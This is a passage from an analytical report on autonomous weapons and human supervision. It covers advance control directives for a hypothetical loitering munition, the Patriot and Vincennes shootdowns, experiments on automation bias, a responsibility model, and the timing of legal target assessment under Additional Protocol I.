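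A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

The two accounts are compatible if the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. In that case, the official's "always" doesn't cover the weapons of the 2030s. The accounts may also be compatible because they use "the loop" in different senses. Under the doctrine's wording, a human is in the loop when a human *initiates* the action. The commander and operator of the loitering munition initiate the action by ordering and carrying out the launch, so the munition could count as having a human in the loop even though no one approves the strike. "Critical operational decisions" could also refer to decisions about missions, which Horowitz says a human always makes.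 On this reading, the official's first claim is true, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about who selects the target.

The claim that the department's AI does not select or strike targets is harder to accept, because Phalanx does both in automatic mode. The official may have meant only newer systems built on machine learning, which Phalanx does not need. Unless the claim is restricted in some such way, it conflicts with more than four decades of American practice.

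### Writing the commander's intent down

Deveraux thinks the directive explains in detail how to get an autonomous weapon approved for development but gives commanders little guidance on using one. He proposes four "pillars" to fill the gap.

*Certification* means training the people who plan for and use these weapons, and recording that they have the skill. *Authority* means that a trained staff completes the normal planning for a lawful attack before the commander orders a launch. Deveraux argues that this planning satisfies the requirement for appropriate judgement, and he warns against reserving the decision for unnecessarily senior officers. *Restrictions* include limits on targets and situations, and a checklist that makes the staff consider each mission's particular risks. *Accountability* means investigating unintended attacks and sharing the lessons, perhaps through a database like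 the military's for aviation accidents.

The Pentagon is beginning to build some of the organisation this would need. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans for a new command to begin operating by October 2027 and directions to the services on career fields in robotics. These career fields could provide people to hold certificates for using autonomous weapons, though belonging to one is not the same as being certified.

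The checklist would show that somebody had thought about the risks. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the Australian researcher Kate Devitt (2023) proposed an "advance control directive", which would also set out the commander's decisions for use during the mission. It is named after the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments to give or withhold if they later cannot decide. A commander would likewise deliberate beforehand and authorise the system to act when events move too fast for a person to respond, or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive. "Meaningful human command" thus relies on a considered authorisation, while meaningful human control usually also requires some ability to act during the attack.

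For the loitering munition, an advance control directive might look like this:

| Entry | What the commander records | What the munition can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop the rocket fire on a nearby town | Nothing, because it cannot judge whether a strike still serves the purpose |
| Target | Truck-mounted rocket launchers | Compare objects with the target profile |
| Place and time | The 10 km square, for two hours | Check its position and its clock |
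| Assumptions | No civilian traffic on the main road before 17:00 | Nothing, unless someone sends it a correction |
| Stop conditions | Do not attack if more than three vehicles are moving together | Hold back if its camera detects and counts them correctly |
| Changes | The operator may shrink the area; only the commander may enlarge it | Accept or refuse commands accordingly |

The munition can act on the target, the boundaries and some of the stop conditions, while the purpose and the assumptions are recorded for people to use. An operator who hears at 15:00 that the road is busy can see at once that the authorisation no longer holds, and an investigator can later find out what the commander believed at launch. If the link fails, only the entries that the munition can measure still have any effect.

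The medical comparison is weak at the same point. When a patient can no longer speak, a doctor reads the directive and asks whether the patient had this situation in mind. No one does this for a munition that has lost its link. The patient also accepts a risk to their own life, while the commander accepts one on behalf of people who have no say.

### A convoy after 90 minutes

Suppose the commander launches the munition at 14:00. Reports show the main road is empty, and the only traffic anyone expects is villagers returning from market after 17:00, an hour after the munition's search time runs out. At 14:40 shelling closes a bridge outside the square, and the police divert traffic. At 15:30, with 30 minutes of search time left, a convoy of twelve lorries carrying families and their belongings enters the square. One lorry has a hot engine and a long load under a tarpaulin, and it fits the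 target profile.

By the standards of Horowitz and Deveraux, the commander may have done everything right. The purpose was lawful, the staff checked the road, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the closed bridge. The commander made an informed decision to use the weapon, but nobody has made a decision about these lorries, and the fact the commander relied on most is no longer true.

If the link works, the operator can pass on the news and the commander can recall the munition or remove the road from its search area. A judgement made after activation would then save the convoy. Horowitz and Deveraux can accept this, since they deny only that every weapon needs such supervision. Their view is harder to defend when the link is down.

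The 2023 directive would not necessarily help at that point. The munition is within its area and time limit, so it has not crossed any measurable limit that would end the engagement. The advance control directive works better, because its stop condition covers a group of twelve vehicles. But that condition would also spare a battery of four launchers driving together, and it would not protect a family in a single lorry. The commander has to make that trade-off at 14:00, before knowing which vehicles will appear.

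Defenders can fairly reply that a gunner also exercises judgement, even though nobody can recall the shell, but the commander's information is by now 90 minutes old. The earlier judgement did not protect the convoy, even if the commander is legally blameless. The duty to verify targets determines whether an attacker may rely on a check that old, and the rules on command responsibility determine whether the commander would answer for the deaths.

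### Keeping missions short and narrow

Foresight becomes less reliable as a mission lasts longer and covers more ground. A simple model gives an idea of how quickly this happens. Suppose that groups of civilians enter an area unexpectedly and at random, at a rate of *r* groups per square kilometre per hour. The chance that at least one enters an area of *A* square kilometres during *T* hours is

*1 − e^(−r × A × T)*

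where *e* is about 2.718. If one unexpected group enters the whole 100 square kilometres every ten hours on average, *r* is 0.001.

| Area searched | Duration | Chance of an unexpected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 2 hours | 18% |
| 100 km² | 30 minutes | 5% |
| 25 km² | 2 hours | 5% |
| 25 km² | 30 minutes | 1% |

The rate is invented, and a group that arrives is killed only if it resembles a target or comes close to one. Real civilians also follow roads, so leaving out a road may help more than leaving out the same area of forest. But the model supports the usual reply to the objection, that commanders can keep missions short and narrow, because halving both the area and the duration cuts the average number of unexpected arrivals to a quarter.

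The commander could divide the square into quarters and search them one after another, with a separate half-hour flight for each. Every square kilometre would get as much search time as before. The total chance of an unexpected arrival in the area being searched would be about 5% instead of 18%, provided the commander got fresh reports before each launch. In the convoy example, the commander would check the road again at 15:00 and 15:30 and so have two chances to learn about the closed bridge.

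This would require more launches and more staff work, and a launcher could move into a quarter that the munition had already searched. There is also a limit to how far the commander can narrow the search. Searching one field for one minute is very safe, but a commander who knows the launcher's position that well could use an ordinary guided missile. Autonomous search is most useful when people don't know where the target is, which is also when they know least about what else the munition will encounter.

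American policy does not guarantee short missions either. The 2023 directive requires the time and area of a mission to be consistent with what the commander and operator intend, but it sets no maximum, so a commander who intends a two-day search of a whole province can comply with that condition. Deveraux would rather have the staff weigh most restrictions for each operation than impose sweeping limits on how forces can use the weapons. The legal limits the ICRC proposes would depend less on each commander's caution.

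One of the three kinds of mission that Deveraux studies is denying ground to an enemy. Armies have long used mines for this, and he examines how autonomous weapons might do the same job. Such a mission cannot be short, because the weapon has to remain active for as long as the ground matters, which could be weeks. A commander could review the area every few hours and renew the authorisation, and the weapon would switch itself off if no renewal arrived. That would keep the commander's information recent, but it would need a link that works on schedule. An enemy who jammed the link could walk across the ground once the last authorisation had expired.

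## Evidence on whether supervising operators catch errors in time

An operator who approves a dive, holds an abort command or renews an authorisation protects civilians only if they notice when the machine is wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from air defence, where crews have supervised highly automated weapons for decades and some of their mistakes led to official inquiries.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

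The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks an object, its software classifies it, and the crew sees the classification as a symbol on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

One was a British Tornado that had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. Such missiles home in on radars. An electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

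The software's description of anti-radiation missiles was broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted it. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for another type of query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

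The crew had a reason to believe the symbol, since nothing had answered the query. But the software also treated a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the lack of a reply was not independent evidence. An operator who checks the loitering munition's "launcher" label by looking at the same blurred heat image the software used similarly lacks independent evidence.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives a figure of under ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. Ten seconds would be too short even for the 11 seconds of work in the earlier munition example. If the crew had a minute, they had time for a second look but little information and no habit of doubting the system. The inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained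 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had this crew waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) draws on a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. A battery near Karbala mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which agreed. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two launches, which killed the pilot.

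Agreement of this kind is strong evidence only if the observers make their mistakes independently. If two batteries each mislabel one aircraft in a hundred for unrelated reasons, both will mislabel the same aircraft in one case out of 10,000. If they share a software flaw, both may do so in one case out of a hundred. Central Command's summary did not explain what had misled the operators, but Hawley reports that earlier tests had shown the Patriot's software misclassifying aircraft. The crews' training did not include that finding.

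The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said its operators had learned to trust the software. The board considered this design necessary for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq, where there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the software had mislabelled one in 4,000 of the campaign's 41,000 flights as a missile, it would have reported about ten false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that always agreed with it would have been wrong in about half of those cases.

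According to public accounts, people still decided to fire in both shootdowns. These cases are therefore closer to the munition variant that waits for a click than to the one with an abort command, and they are evidence against the idea that requiring approval is enough.

Hawley calculates that two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the campaign, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. This figure leaves out every false missile that a crew recognised and did not shoot at, so it doesn't show how often crews missed errors. They missed two out of two if they recognised no false missiles, but two out of 22 if they recognised 20. Accident inquiries can show how an error got past supervisors in real combat, but not how often that happens.

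They can also show whether the supervisors were doing their job as their service defined it. Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had not been negligent and had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills for following other air traffic had atrophied during 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. The Army's own board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticised "rote drills" and called the Patriot too lethal for crews trained "to such a limited standard".

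### When the crew overrules the machine

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and substituted a wrong judgement. The Navy's inquiry gave a slightly different account, finding that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. In both accounts, the crew made the fatal error even though the system had better information.

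Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it complicates the lesson of the Patriot cases, because a force that responded to the loss of the Tornado by teaching its crews to distrust their screens would make another *Vincennes* more likely. Operators need to know when the software tends to be right, which is much harder to teach than general trust or distrust.

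In December 2024, after Houthi missile and drone attacks in the Red Sea, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 returning to its own carrier and narrowly missed another. Both airmen survived. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the Navy attributed the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members speaking up when they think a shipmate is making a mistake. It is unclear from the summary whether the crew trusted its equipment too much or too little, but the summary suggests that adding people to a decision helps only if they are willing to contradict each other.

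### Experiments on automation bias

In an experiment, unlike an accident inquiry, researchers can decide in advance when the machine will be wrong and count how often people follow it. The largest experiment with a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The study measured both automation bias and algorithm aversion by comparing the answers before and after the advice.

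People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with shallow knowledge of a subject overestimate what they know. The results also varied with the difficulty of the task and with how much testing and training the algorithm or analyst was said to have had.

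For the loitering munition, this suggests that a one-day course on its software might be worse than a long one because it could make a wary operator overconfident.

A later study by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin suggests that military personnel behave differently from the general public on this kind of identification task. Horowitz and Kahn had defended using the general public in their earlier study by arguing that there was no reason to expect a difference. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed the same experiment, and the researchers compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and judged better when to trust the algorithm.

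Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI and decisions in war probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. The academy selects its students, and only 45% of the cadets who received the invitation finished the survey. The public sample also answered at least two years earlier, before many people had much experience with AI. Comparing new cadets with graduating ones, or cadets randomly assigned to different courses, would give better evidence about the effect of training.

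Neither experiment reproduced the conditions a Patriot crew faces in combat. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey and were under no threat. These studies can show how a person weighs a machine's advice when calm, but not what the same person would do after six hours on watch, with seconds to decide and a real fear of dying.

Low stakes can also make experiments overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments in which people worked with AI, found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task market, who often judged matters they knew nothing about and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field, and where experts on realistic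 tasks did show bias, the evidence was much weaker. Some of the bias in the literature may therefore be carelessness about tasks that don't matter to the participants. Operators of real weapons have much stronger reasons to care, but the Patriot crews also cared and still failed to catch errors in time.

Researchers distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as by approving an attack on the lorry full of pipes. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert, such as overlooking a family beside a real launcher because the software drew no box around them. Experience does not always help. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. After years of flying with systems that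 nearly always raise an alarm when something is wrong, pilots may assume all is well when they hear no alarm.

### Reliable software and long watches

The same reasoning suggests that operators supervise software less well when it performs well. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

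More accurate software can reduce wrongful strikes even if its operators catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one version of a munition's software is wrong in 10 of every 100 matches, and an alert operator catches eight of those errors, leaving two wrongful strikes. A better version is wrong only once in 100 matches, but its bored operator catches only one in five errors. That leaves 0.8 wrongful strikes per 100 matches, less than half as many as with the first version. A commander who assumed that the operator would still catch 80% of the errors would expect only 0.2, a quarter of the actual number.

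In a non-military experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) gave people an AI's predictions while they checked facts online. People put less effort into checking when the AI was confident. Yet they also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident about their own evidence. One person can therefore show both of the weaknesses in the accident record, checking less carefully and then trusting their own findings too much.

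Time on watch also affects how well people detect rare events. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines on long patrols. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported its rare jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. The loitering munition also searches for two hours, and when it works as intended, its operator sees almost nothing of interest.

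Operators are more likely to miss errors when they are doing several tasks at once. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers often failed to notice when that system missed a fault, especially if it had been consistently reliable, but they did well when monitoring it was their only task. The earlier calculation for two munitions assumed that the operator looks at the first alert as soon as it appears. An operator who is redrawing another munition's search area will start later and may miss even the first alert.

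These laboratory tasks are simpler and duller than combat, so their error rates don't apply to it. The general pattern probably still holds in combat, because it depends on the limits of human attention rather than on any particular weapon.

### A formula for the human's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to try to quantify how much of an outcome a human supervisor determines. By "responsibility" they mean this causal share, not blame.

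The model relies on entropy, written *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because nobody can predict it, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let *Z* be what the whole system finally does, and let the *Y* terms be everything the machine measures, infers and chooses. The human's share is

*Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)*

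The top line is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for somebody who already knows everything the machine did. If the machine's output settles the outcome, nothing remains and the human's share is 0. If knowing the machine's output gives no help in predicting the outcome, the share is 1. For a weapon whose software labels each object "target" or "not a target" and whose operator then makes the final choice, only one *Y* matters, and the formula shrinks to

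*Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)*

Suppose that attack and no attack are equally likely, so *H(Z)* is 1 bit. The operator follows the software 95% of the time and departs from it at random in the other 5%. The remaining uncertainty is

*−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29 bits*

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. This is surprisingly high for an operator who disagrees with the software in only one of every 20 decisions, and whose disagreements are unrelated to whether the software was right.

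The table shows why this matters. It assumes that the software is wrong in 2% of cases, equally often in each direction.

| What the operator does | Human's share | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0 | 2% |
| Overrules it only when it is wrong | 0.14 | 0% |
| Overrules it at random in 5% of cases | 0.29 | 6.8% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |

The formula measures how unpredictable the operator makes the outcome, not how much the operator improves it. An operator who decides at random gets the maximum score, and a perfect supervisor gets half of that. An operator who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would score 0, even though 98% of the decisions would be wrong, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the outcome.

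This objection applies to the score as a standard of good supervision, which Douer and Meyer do not claim it to be. When they apply the model to weapons, they assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how reliable the software is and would never overrule it at random. They also warn that operators who interfere more than necessary will probably impair performance. But real operators are not perfectly rational, and a government that had to prove "meaningful" control to its treaty partners might be tempted to rely on a single number. It could raise that number by installing worse software, since in the model a rational human's share rises as the machine becomes less capable.

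Under those assumptions, Douer and Meyer's model is more useful for identifying supervisors who contribute almost nothing. When the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, and both place the same value on hits and mistakes, the human's share falls below 20%. When the machine is three times as good, the share is close to zero. The share is the same whether the human has to approve each attack or may only veto it, because the human uses the same information either way. As Douer and Meyer acknowledge, the model leaves out time, so it doesn't cover the case of the frozen screen, where requiring approval is safer than relying on a veto.

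Douer and Meyer conclude that people have a significant share only when they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. Similarly, the British board in the Patriot inquiry thought that a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. For the munition, a phone call from a village might contribute more than a sharper copy of the video the software has already analysed.

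### Whether better training and design would help

Supporters of supervision can reply that all this evidence is about bad supervision. The Patriot crews had poor training, displays and communications, and a military could fix all three. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it.

Hawley's team, which had studied the 2003 shootdowns, watched a 2006 test of upgraded Patriot software that was meant to correct many of the faults. The test also included a larger command post, modelled on those of Navy cruisers, because the Army had accepted that two people in a van could no longer make firing decisions safely. Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that cause them, were still "all-too-frequent". Crews had completed the scheduled training but had not reached the expected standard. The Army's evaluators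 concluded that the upgraded system required more of its operators than the Army's existing training prepared them for.

The crews never properly received better training, so this case doesn't show that such training fails. Hawley says that inadequate training undermines a test's validity. The case does show how easily an institution can fail to make a fix, even after three deaths, several inquiries and a clear recommendation. A treaty or directive that relies on effective supervision depends on every force doing better than this one did.

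The cadet study is the most encouraging evidence that education can help, though it leaves the cause uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best arrangement in their experiment was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases, along with the AI's prediction. That would save an operator's attention for the cases that need it. Using this arrangement with the munition would be dangerous, however, because a load of warm pipes on a lorry may produce a confident match. The arrangement works only if the software is usually right when it is confident, and a commander can't count on that in a place where nobody has tested the software.

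Giving each operator fewer weapons to supervise has the most predictable benefit, because two alerts are then less likely to arrive at once. But this requires more operators, and a military short of soldiers may not have them.

A force could measure how well its supervisors catch errors by adding false matches to training flights without telling the operators which ones are false. Hawley quotes a similar recommendation from the Defense Science Board, which called for exercises with "unbriefed surprises". If operators caught all of 29 false matches, the force could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of such errors, because operators who catch exactly 90% would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

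The test is hard to make realistic. If a false match normally occurs once in ten two-hour flights, operators would have to watch for about 580 hours to encounter 29 false matches. Showing them all in one afternoon would be much quicker, but the operators would soon learn to expect mistakes and would look harder at each picture than on a real mission.

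## When the legal assessment of a target must be made

Even a well-trained operator will miss some false matches. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify what they are attacking, though the law of armed conflict doesn't require them to be right every time. People who fire a missile at a known launcher can verify the target before they fire. Lawyers disagree about when, or whether, people can do so for a weapon that finds its own target.

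States have also disagreed about who owes this duty. During the protocol's negotiation in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry it out. Sari finds that most state practice now supports a wider view. The British military manual, for example, places responsibility on everyone from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative, if they have some discretion in how to carry out the attack. By that test, the duty covers the loitering munition's commander and probably also an operator who can redraw the search area or abort a dive. It does not cover an operator who can only watch, because that operator has no such discretion.

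### The ICRC's case for assessing every strike in advance

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", so each strike by an autonomous weapon has to comply with the rules on attacks. The protocol doesn't specify when an attack begins, but the ICRC holds that it begins when the weapon is activated. On this view, if a commander launches a munition at 14:00 and it hits something at 15:30, the attack began at 14:00. By then the commander must already have assessed that strike and every other strike the munition could make.

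The ICRC argues that people must make the legal assessments and can do so only before activation, because the weapon acts without them afterwards. It also cites the 1996 rules on mines, under which several of the usual restrictions on attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays a mine.

People can sometimes assess a strike after activating an autonomous weapon, not only before. The weapon doesn't need human intervention after activation, but many such weapons allow it, and an operator watching a video link can still judge whether a target is lawful. The ICRC partly accepts this. It wants commanders to keep collecting information during an attack where feasible and considers instructions issued beforehand insufficient on their own. In effect, the commander must complete an assessment at activation and then correct it whenever possible.

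Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) discuss other starting points for an attack in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study with the same main title as the ICRC's paper. An attack might begin when the weapon first puts somebody in direct danger, which could be at activation, when the weapon identifies a possible target, or only when it selects one. The United States has argued that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

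The choice of starting point affects what the commander must assess and when. If the munition takes 15 minutes to fly to the square and the attack begins on arrival, the commander's assessment has to include anything learned during the flight. An operator who loads a new target profile in mid-flight may have begun a new attack, which would presumably need a new assessment, while an operator who only pauses and resumes the search may not need one.

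In 2021 states had yet to explain in detail how long an advance assessment stays valid. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the dominant view was that the more the surroundings change and the more likely civilians are to be there, the closer to the strike the assessment must be made. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) has since provided governments with a set of air, land and naval cases, with questions about legal compliance, that could help them work out more precise answers.

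### Sari's four elements of verification

Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual object the weapon will strike, so nobody can fulfil it until the weapon has found that object. A commander may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the long, warm vehicle under the munition's camera is a launcher or a lorry. The treaty's wording supports Sari's argument, since it requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked" rather than a category of objectives.

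Judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar approach. In a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, they looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. They did not accept a bare claim that enemy troops might have been inside the walls as a defence. In another case, they refused to judge attacks by the general character of the zones where they took place. These cases suggest that a commander could not justify a strike on the lorry merely by pointing out that somebody had been firing rockets from the square. They don't settle whether a software match is good enough evidence.

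Military procedures also require a check shortly before an attack. NATO doctrine calls for forces to positively identify an object just before they engage it, even if headquarters approved the target weeks earlier. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require attackers to keep reassessing a target until they strike, even after it has been put on an approved list. The commander's order at 14:00 is like an entry on such a list, except that it specifies only a type of object rather than a particular target.

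Sari divides verification into four elements:

- *Information gathering*: finding out what the object is and what is happening around it.
- *Reliability assessment*: judging how far to trust that information.
- *Legal characterisation*: deciding whether the object is a military objective that the law allows the attacker to strike.
- *Individuation*: confirming that the object about to come under attack is the one to which those findings apply.

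Sari then works out who performs each element in two model weapons. One is based on the Harpy, a munition that searches for and attacks radars, and the other on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software learns beforehand what a type of target looks like. In standard use, a pilot assigns each SPICE-250 a particular target. In Sari's model, the weapon would instead search an area for several types of target, such as mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, rank what it finds and divide its attacks among them.

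| Element | Harpy model | SPICE-250 model | Munition hunting launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People compile the library of radar signatures; weapon detects emissions | People develop the target categories; weapon searches and detects objects | Commander studies reports about the square; munition's camera records the object |
| Reliability assessment | People set the required confidence; weapon tests each match against it | The same, using visual features the software has learned | People set the threshold; munition scores the object; operator may check the picture |
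| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, for every category | People, before launch, for rocket launchers in general |
| Individuation | Weapon | Weapon, which also tracks the object until impact | Munition, unless an operator looks at the object and confirms it |

In both of Sari's models, people decide which categories are lawful targets. The Harpy searches for a hostile radar's emissions, the feature that defines its target category, whereas the SPICE-250 model relies on visual features that usually accompany a particular type of military vehicle. If the software has learned the wrong features, the weapon can strike the wrong object even though people classified the category correctly. If the software could also adjust its own profiles or thresholds, it would start to change people's legal classification.

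Like the Harpy, the loitering munition has one category of target, but it identifies targets by heat and shape, which are much less direct evidence than the Harpy uses. Suppose it mistakes the lorry carrying steel pipes for a rocket launcher. The commander's legal characterisation was still correct, because rocket launchers are military objectives. The error occurred at 15:30, when the munition classified this vehicle as a launcher from a misleading image. An operator with a working link could have checked that classification, but without a link only the munition could do so.

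### Proportionality depends on the actual target

Attackers must compare the civilian harm they expect with the military advantage they anticipate. Sari argues that nobody can estimate either without knowing what the target is, where it is and what surrounds it. The rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so it doesn't cover the lorry, which nobody may attack. Attackers therefore have to verify the target first, and when the munition selects the target, this can happen only after activation.

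When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires attackers to choose the one that puts civilians in the least danger. If the munition finds one launcher in a field and another beside a farmhouse, a person or the software must make that choice after launch, because neither location was known before.

Sari therefore considers an assessment at activation only a forecast, which cannot satisfy the proportionality rule. The ICRC requires the forecast to cover every possible strike, including the worst one. Suppose nine of the ten places where a launcher might be are empty fields and the tenth is the yard of a busy clinic. The expected harm averaged across all ten could look small, but the harm from a strike on the yard might be excessive. The commander would have to remove the clinic from the search area or use another weapon. A commander can do this for buildings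 because they don't move, but not for a family that stops beside a launcher an hour after activation.

The military advantage can change too. Destroying a launcher at 14:10, while it is firing on a town, may be worth much more than destroying it at 15:50, after its crew has run out of rockets. Some states assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole" rather than strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes are related, as when munitions hit several radars in one air-defence system. By analogy, the commander might count strikes on a single rocket battery together, but could not use the advantage from one strike to justify an unrelated one.

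The wording of the proportionality rule supports the ICRC's argument. The rule forbids *launching* an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm, and activating the munition is the last act of launching that a person performs. If the rule applied only after the munition had chosen a target, a commander would seem to be free to send the munition over a crowded market.

Sari denies that commanders escape their duties in this way. They have to arrange beforehand for the assessment to happen later, and he considers three ways to do so:

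- *Return to a person.* The munition sends its picture to an operator, who weighs the harm. This takes time and needs a link.
- *Use software.* The munition does the weighing itself. There is near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and current AI lacks the judgement it requires.
- *Break off.* The munition abandons any attack that might harm civilians. This demands less of the technology but makes the weapon much less useful.

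Breaking off an attack would be a poor option for the loitering munition because its software would have to distinguish civilians from the launcher's crew and avoid damaging barns and other civilian objects. Sari expects avoiding the objects to be harder than avoiding people. Returning the decision to a person is easier with this munition than with most weapons because it can circle while the operator looks.

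### Must somebody be able to cancel the attack?

Article 57(2)(b) sets out a duty, separate from the duty to verify, to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. This duty arises only when the unlawfulness "becomes apparent". The drafters expected some advance judgements to go wrong. A 1973 commentary on the draft protocol explained that people who launch an attack needed their own duties because earlier observations might be partly mistaken and circumstances might have changed since the planning.

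According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, some states and experts think the general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians requires legal assessments throughout an autonomous weapon's operation. They infer that the weapon must remain under some form of direct supervision, with a person able to stop it. This reading also has a practical basis, because without a requirement to keep a communication link with the weapon, a commander could avoid ever having to cancel an attack by ensuring that no new information about the attack could arrive.

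Others reply that the duty extends only to what is feasible at the time. On their reading, a commander with no link to the munition has no duty to recall it. They think the law protects civilians at an earlier stage, by requiring the commander to foresee the weapon's effects and consider other weapons and tactics that would cause less harm.

This second reading fits the treaty's wording better, since nothing becomes apparent to a commander who receives no information. But Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out that it leaves open what "at the time" means. If it means after launch, a commander who chose a munition without a link can no longer be at fault for failing to stop it. But choosing that munition may itself have been the breach if the phrase refers to the time of activation.

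A commander may also receive information without being able to control the weapon. Suppose a village official phones to report that a convoy of families has entered the square. It is now apparent that attacking the convoy would be unlawful, but the munition has no command link, so the commander can't call it back. The commander may still be able to warn the convoy or ask the police to stop it. On the narrower reading, the duty to cancel requires nothing further, though the duty of constant care could still require these measures if feasible.

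### When choosing a weapon without a link breaches the law

The ICRC originally gave negotiators two draft versions of the duty to verify targets. The stricter one would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives. Britain objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic, and Belgium argued that the duty should concern the means attackers use, not the result they achieve. The final text requires attackers to do everything "feasible", meaning whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

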